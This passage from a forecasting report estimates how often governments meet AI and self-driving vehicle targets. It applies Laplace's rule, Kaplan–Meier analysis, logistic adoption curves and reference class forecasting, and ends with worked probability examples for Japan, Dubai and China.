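lenient: (5 + 1) ÷ (14 + 2) = 38%

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a forecaster who has seen no successes does not conclude that success is impossible. Forecasters often use it to estimate base rates, according to *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022).

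The same assumption gives a 95% range of 4–40% for the strict success rate and 16–62% for the lenient one. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample is not random and ten of the 14 targets are about self-driving vehicles.

Using only those ten vehicle targets, of which governments met two, raises the strict estimate to 25% but widens the range to 6–52%. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes this trade-off, in which the cases in a narrow class are more similar but too few. For fusion power, which has no existing plants to compare with, one of the reviewed studies recommends using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The same reasoning is the best argument for keeping drones and household robots in the same class as driverless buses.

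### How long a late target might take

Nobody knows the final slip ratio of an open case such as Britain's 2017 target for driverless cars, which has reached 2.2 so far.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes these patients for as long as their status is known. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the method with cancer data.

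The calculation below covers 13 of the 14 threshold targets, scored strictly. It leaves out South Korea's AI textbooks, because the government abandoned that target. Each time a government reaches a target, the share still unmet changes as follows:

new share = old share × (1 − targets reached ÷ targets still under observation)

| Slip ratio | Target reached | Still under observation just before | Share still unmet afterwards |
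|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Dubai's paid taxis without a driver | 13 | 12/13 = 92% |
| Below 1 | China's commercial Level 4 services | 12 | 92% × 11/12 = 85% |
| 1.1 | Japan's first driverless service | 11 | 85% × 10/11 = 77% |
| 2.4 | Dubai's self-driving taxis, promised for 2024 | 2 | 77% × 1/2 = 38% |

The nine open cases have no rows of their own, but each counts in the third column up to its last known slip ratio. Eight of them leave the calculation at ratios between 1.1 and 2.4, without counting as successes. The American target for civil drones, with a slip ratio of at least 3.7, stays in throughout.

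On this estimate, governments reach 23% of threshold targets within 1.1 times the official wait. If a forecaster drops the open cases, only four targets remain, and governments reached three of them within that time. The share reached on time or almost on time would then appear to be 75%.

The last row rests on two cases, so the 38% is very unreliable. Clark and colleagues suggest ending such curves where few cases remain. But 77% of the targets were still unmet at twice the official wait, which suggests that doubling a government's timetable is too optimistic for threshold targets.

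The method also assumes that an open case is as likely to succeed later as any other case that has lasted as long. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) call this independent censoring in *Censoring in Clinical Trials*. This assumption is doubtful here because a year's delay barely raises the slip ratio of a long promise, so long promises that are still open drop out of the calculation at low ratios. If long promises also tend to involve harder technology, the estimate is too optimistic.

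For a target that is already overdue, Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a rough check. If something has not happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is:

t ÷ (T + t)

The rule can estimate the chance that Britain will have a passenger service without a safety driver by the end of 2027. The result depends heavily on when the clock starts:

from the 2017 announcement: 1.07 ÷ (9.04 + 1.07) = 11%

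from the opening of permit applications in May 2026: 1.07 ÷ (0.56 + 1.07) = 66%

The 11% is too low, because companies could not apply for these permits for most of those nine years. The 66% is probably too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs poorly when the observation period is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. One such reason is that no company had finished even the first stage in London by September. A forecast of around 40% seems reasonable.

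### Comparing required and recent growth

For diffusion targets, recent growth is usually more informative than the base rate. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 19.95% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). If it keeps rising by 6.45 percentage points a year, the share in 2030 will be:

19.95 + 5 × 6.45 = 52%

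Adoption often speeds up at first and slows down later, when the remaining firms are harder to persuade. A logistic curve describes this pattern by assuming that the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate:

2024: 13.5 ÷ 86.5 = 0.156

2025: 19.95 ÷ 80.05 = 0.249, which is 1.597 times as high

2030: 0.249 × 1.597⁵ = 2.59

share in 2030: 2.59 ÷ (1 + 2.59) = 72%

If adoption grows in a straight line, it would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year to reach the European Commission's level of 75% in 2030, far above the recent 6.45. If it follows a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters would have to grow by 64% a year, only slightly faster than the recent 60%.

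This curve assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If some never will, the denominator should include only the firms that might still adopt it. For example, if adoption levels off at 70%, the 2025 ratio is 19.95 ÷ (70 − 19.95), or 0.399.

| Ceiling | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 60% | 53% |

A ceiling of 60% gives almost the same result as the straight line. Two years of data are not enough to tell which ceiling is right, and if it is below 75%, firms will never reach the target.

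The starting year affects the forecast even more. With a 100% ceiling and The Sofia Globe's figures for earlier years, growth since 2021 implies that 49% of firms will use AI in 2030, while growth since 2023 implies 77%. The Commission projects 54%. A probability of about one in five that 75% of firms use AI by 2030 would allow for the faster curves without assuming they are right.

The EU's legal target, which also counts cloud services and data analytics, is much easier to meet. The combined share needs to rise by 2.4 points a year to reach 75% by 2030, little more than half its recent pace. The Commission expects the EU to fall just short, but a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of meeting the target at 60–70%.

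### Adjusting the starting figure

Adjustments are easier to keep consistent when made in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The strict base rate for threshold targets is 19%, or odds of 3 ÷ 13 = 0.23. If a forecaster thinks finished rules double the odds, the odds rise to 0.46, a probability of 32%. The forecaster has to judge the size of this effect, because 26 cases are too few to measure the effect of each factor.

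A forecaster should adjust the probability a lot for penalties only if the people who face them control the work. Government money should count for more once it is committed to vehicles or services than when it has only paid for trials. Rules should count as finished once companies can apply for permission under them.

A service already working elsewhere should raise the probability only modestly. Governments set five of the threshold targets for vehicles after California approved paid driverless rides in June 2022, and they met one of the five on time. That one was Dubai's promise of paid driverless taxis, and Dubai also had agreements with suppliers whose cars were already on its roads.

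Forecasters can also disregard the base rate by finding reasons why the new case is special. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) recommends adjusting the base rate only on strong evidence that a project is better or worse than past ones, because each adjustment can bring back the original bias.

### Evidence from construction and public procurement

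Planners call this general approach reference class forecasting. They choose a set of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project within it. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this moves the forecast towards the average of past projects and widens its range.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives percentages for officials to add to their estimates when they lack better evidence:

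| Type of project | Added time | Added capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Equipment and development, including IT | 10–54% | 10–200% |

The upper figures are averages from past projects at the outline business case stage, not worst cases. Officials start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with specific causes of delay, with independent checks that they have done so. A five-year IT project would start with an estimate of 5 × 1.54 = 7.7 years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) keeps this approach but tells public bodies to use data on their own past forecasting errors where they have it.

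How much time to add to an official date also depends on the acceptable risk of delay. For 200 nuclear projects, *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) estimates that schedules needed 40% more time for an even chance of being met and 104% more for an 80% chance.

The best evidence that the method works is about costs. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the 2003 rule with an earlier government study of 50 public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The paper also found that 62% of the British projects stayed within budget, where the aim was 50%. In the United States, where planners used a different method, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget, where the aim was 70%.

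The comparison has weaknesses. The earlier British group was not limited to transport, and Park could include only completed projects. The study did not test schedules.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong figures by leaving out each of 18 projects in turn and calculating the required addition to cost from the other 17. The addition that should be enough half the time was enough for nine projects (50%), and the one that should be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14 (78%).

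The same kind of test works on the 14 threshold targets, with each one forecast from the other 13. This gives a forecast of 20% for each missed target and 13% for each met one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting met as 1 and missed as 0, so lower is better.

| Forecast for every target | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Certain to be met | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
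| Laplace's rule, leaving out the target itself | 0.14 |
| Certain to be missed | 0.14 |

Forecasting from the base rate works far better than trusting the official date but no better than always predicting failure. A forecaster has to use the details of each case to identify the few targets that governments will meet.

Critics dispute both the method and its explanation of why estimates are too low. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, a study of a Danish project, concludes that reference class forecasting did not make cost estimates more accurate. Cantarelli and colleagues report mostly favourable results but find cases where existing methods worked just as well. They add that sponsors may lower their first estimates if they know someone will raise them later. Ministers could similarly announce earlier dates if everyone began adding a standard delay.

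The construction figures are also too small for threshold targets. Even the 104% addition for nuclear projects implies that 80% finish within about twice the planned time, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that only 23% of threshold targets are reached by then. An approved construction project has a budget, a design and someone in charge, while many political targets have none of these. Some construction samples, including Hong Kong's, also exclude unfinished projects.

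### Does faster AI progress make old delays irrelevant?

AI improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026, so delays from 2015 or 2020 may be a poor guide to 2030. This objection is strongest for software people can use on devices they already own. A firm can start using an AI tool without waiting for a new vehicle or a traffic law, which is one reason to take the faster growth curves for European firms seriously.

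Recent deadlines for threshold targets do not yet show a clear improvement. Governments met one of the six they set in 2022 or later and one of the eight they set earlier. Laplace's rule gives 25% for the recent group and 20% for the older one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Much of the recent delay came from problems that better AI would not have solved, such as Britain's lack of a permit scheme and the price of Japan's automated buses. But better AI should reduce the need for human help at difficult junctions, which also held back services in Japan.

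For equipment and development projects, HM Treasury's guidance attributes 20% of the extra time to the degree of innovation and 19% to technology. The other 61% comes from causes such as contracts, weak suppliers, poor business cases and legislation. If AI removed all the delay from innovation and technology, the added time would fall from 54% to 33%, and a five-year project would take about 6.6 years instead of 7.7. These percentages come from a 2002 study of older projects, so the proportions for AI could be quite different.

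Even a large technical gain may not change the date if other work done at the same time takes as long as the technical work was expected to. Suppose the software and the rules are developed in parallel and each need four years, and a factory then needs another year to build the vehicles. If AI halves the time for the software, the service still starts after five years, because the factory has to wait for the rules. A forecaster should estimate the time for software, rules, vehicles and budgets separately, and shorten only the parts that AI is likely to speed up.

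### Three worked examples

These probabilities illustrate the procedure. They depend on judgements that another forecaster could reasonably make differently.

| Target | Strict question | Lenient question |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: 10,000 vehicles in fiscal 2030 | 10,000 in service with no staff on board: 9% | Vehicles with staff on board also count: 30% |
| Dubai: 25% of trips driverless by 2030 | 25% by a published method that counts only trips without a driver: 2% | The government announces at least 25%: 90% |
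| China: 70% penetration by 2027 | 70% of adults use an AI agent every week: 10% | The government announces success by the end of 2028: 75% |

**Japan.** Governments met two of the 12 diffusion targets on the strict reading, so Laplace's rule gives 3 ÷ 14 = 21%, or odds of 0.27. The growth test is discouraging, because the fleet must almost quadruple every year to go from 10 vehicles in fiscal 2025 to 10,000 in fiscal 2030. The number of places with Level 4 services grew from one to 11 in three years, or about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, 10 vehicles would become about 540 by fiscal 2030.

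Places are not the same as vehicles, and one large taxi fleet could raise the total quickly. The law is also in place, and carmakers plan mass production from fiscal 2027. The 9% comes from cutting the odds to a quarter for the growth required and then raising them by half for these advantages:

0.27 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.10, or a probability of 9%

The lenient figure is higher because officials could also count vehicles with drivers.

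The ministry's illustrative path has about 1,000 vehicles in fiscal 2027, which gives an early check. If Japan gets there, the strict probability might rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, it might fall to 4%. With a 20% chance of getting there, these figures agree with the forecast today:

20% × 30% + 80% × 4% = 9%

Dubai officials reported 20.4% in September 2025 and need only another 4.6 points in just over five years, so they will very probably announce success if they keep the same method.

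The rough estimate of the metro's share, 11.7%, leads to the opposite forecast. Dubai would need another 13.3 percentage points, or about three a year, but the metro's share has grown by only about 0.3 points a year since 2016. Robotaxis would have to supply roughly 850,000 trips a day to fill the gap. At 20 trips a day each, that would take more than 42,000 cars, and Dubai had 144 in August 2026. Attracting more people to the metro would reduce the number needed, but probably not by enough.

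China's original target cannot be scored, so the strict question in the table is a substitute. The 10% estimate for that question is the least certain of the six figures because there is no comparable starting level for weekly use of agents. The diffusion base rate of 21% is a reasonable starting point, but the estimate should be lower because the State Council allowed little more than two years for a new kind of software to reach most people.

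The lenient figure is much higher because officials can choose how to count, but it is only 75% because they may never announce a result.

A forecaster who doesn't know which question someone will use has to weight the two answers. If the two are equally likely, the probability that someone will judge China's target met is:

50% × 75% + 50% × 10% = 43%

Finding out which question applies would matter more than a small change in either forecast. Forecasting platforms do not seem to have public questions about any of the three targets, so there is no crowd forecast to compare against. A question about China's target would need to specify the population, what counts as use, and which survey will decide the answer.
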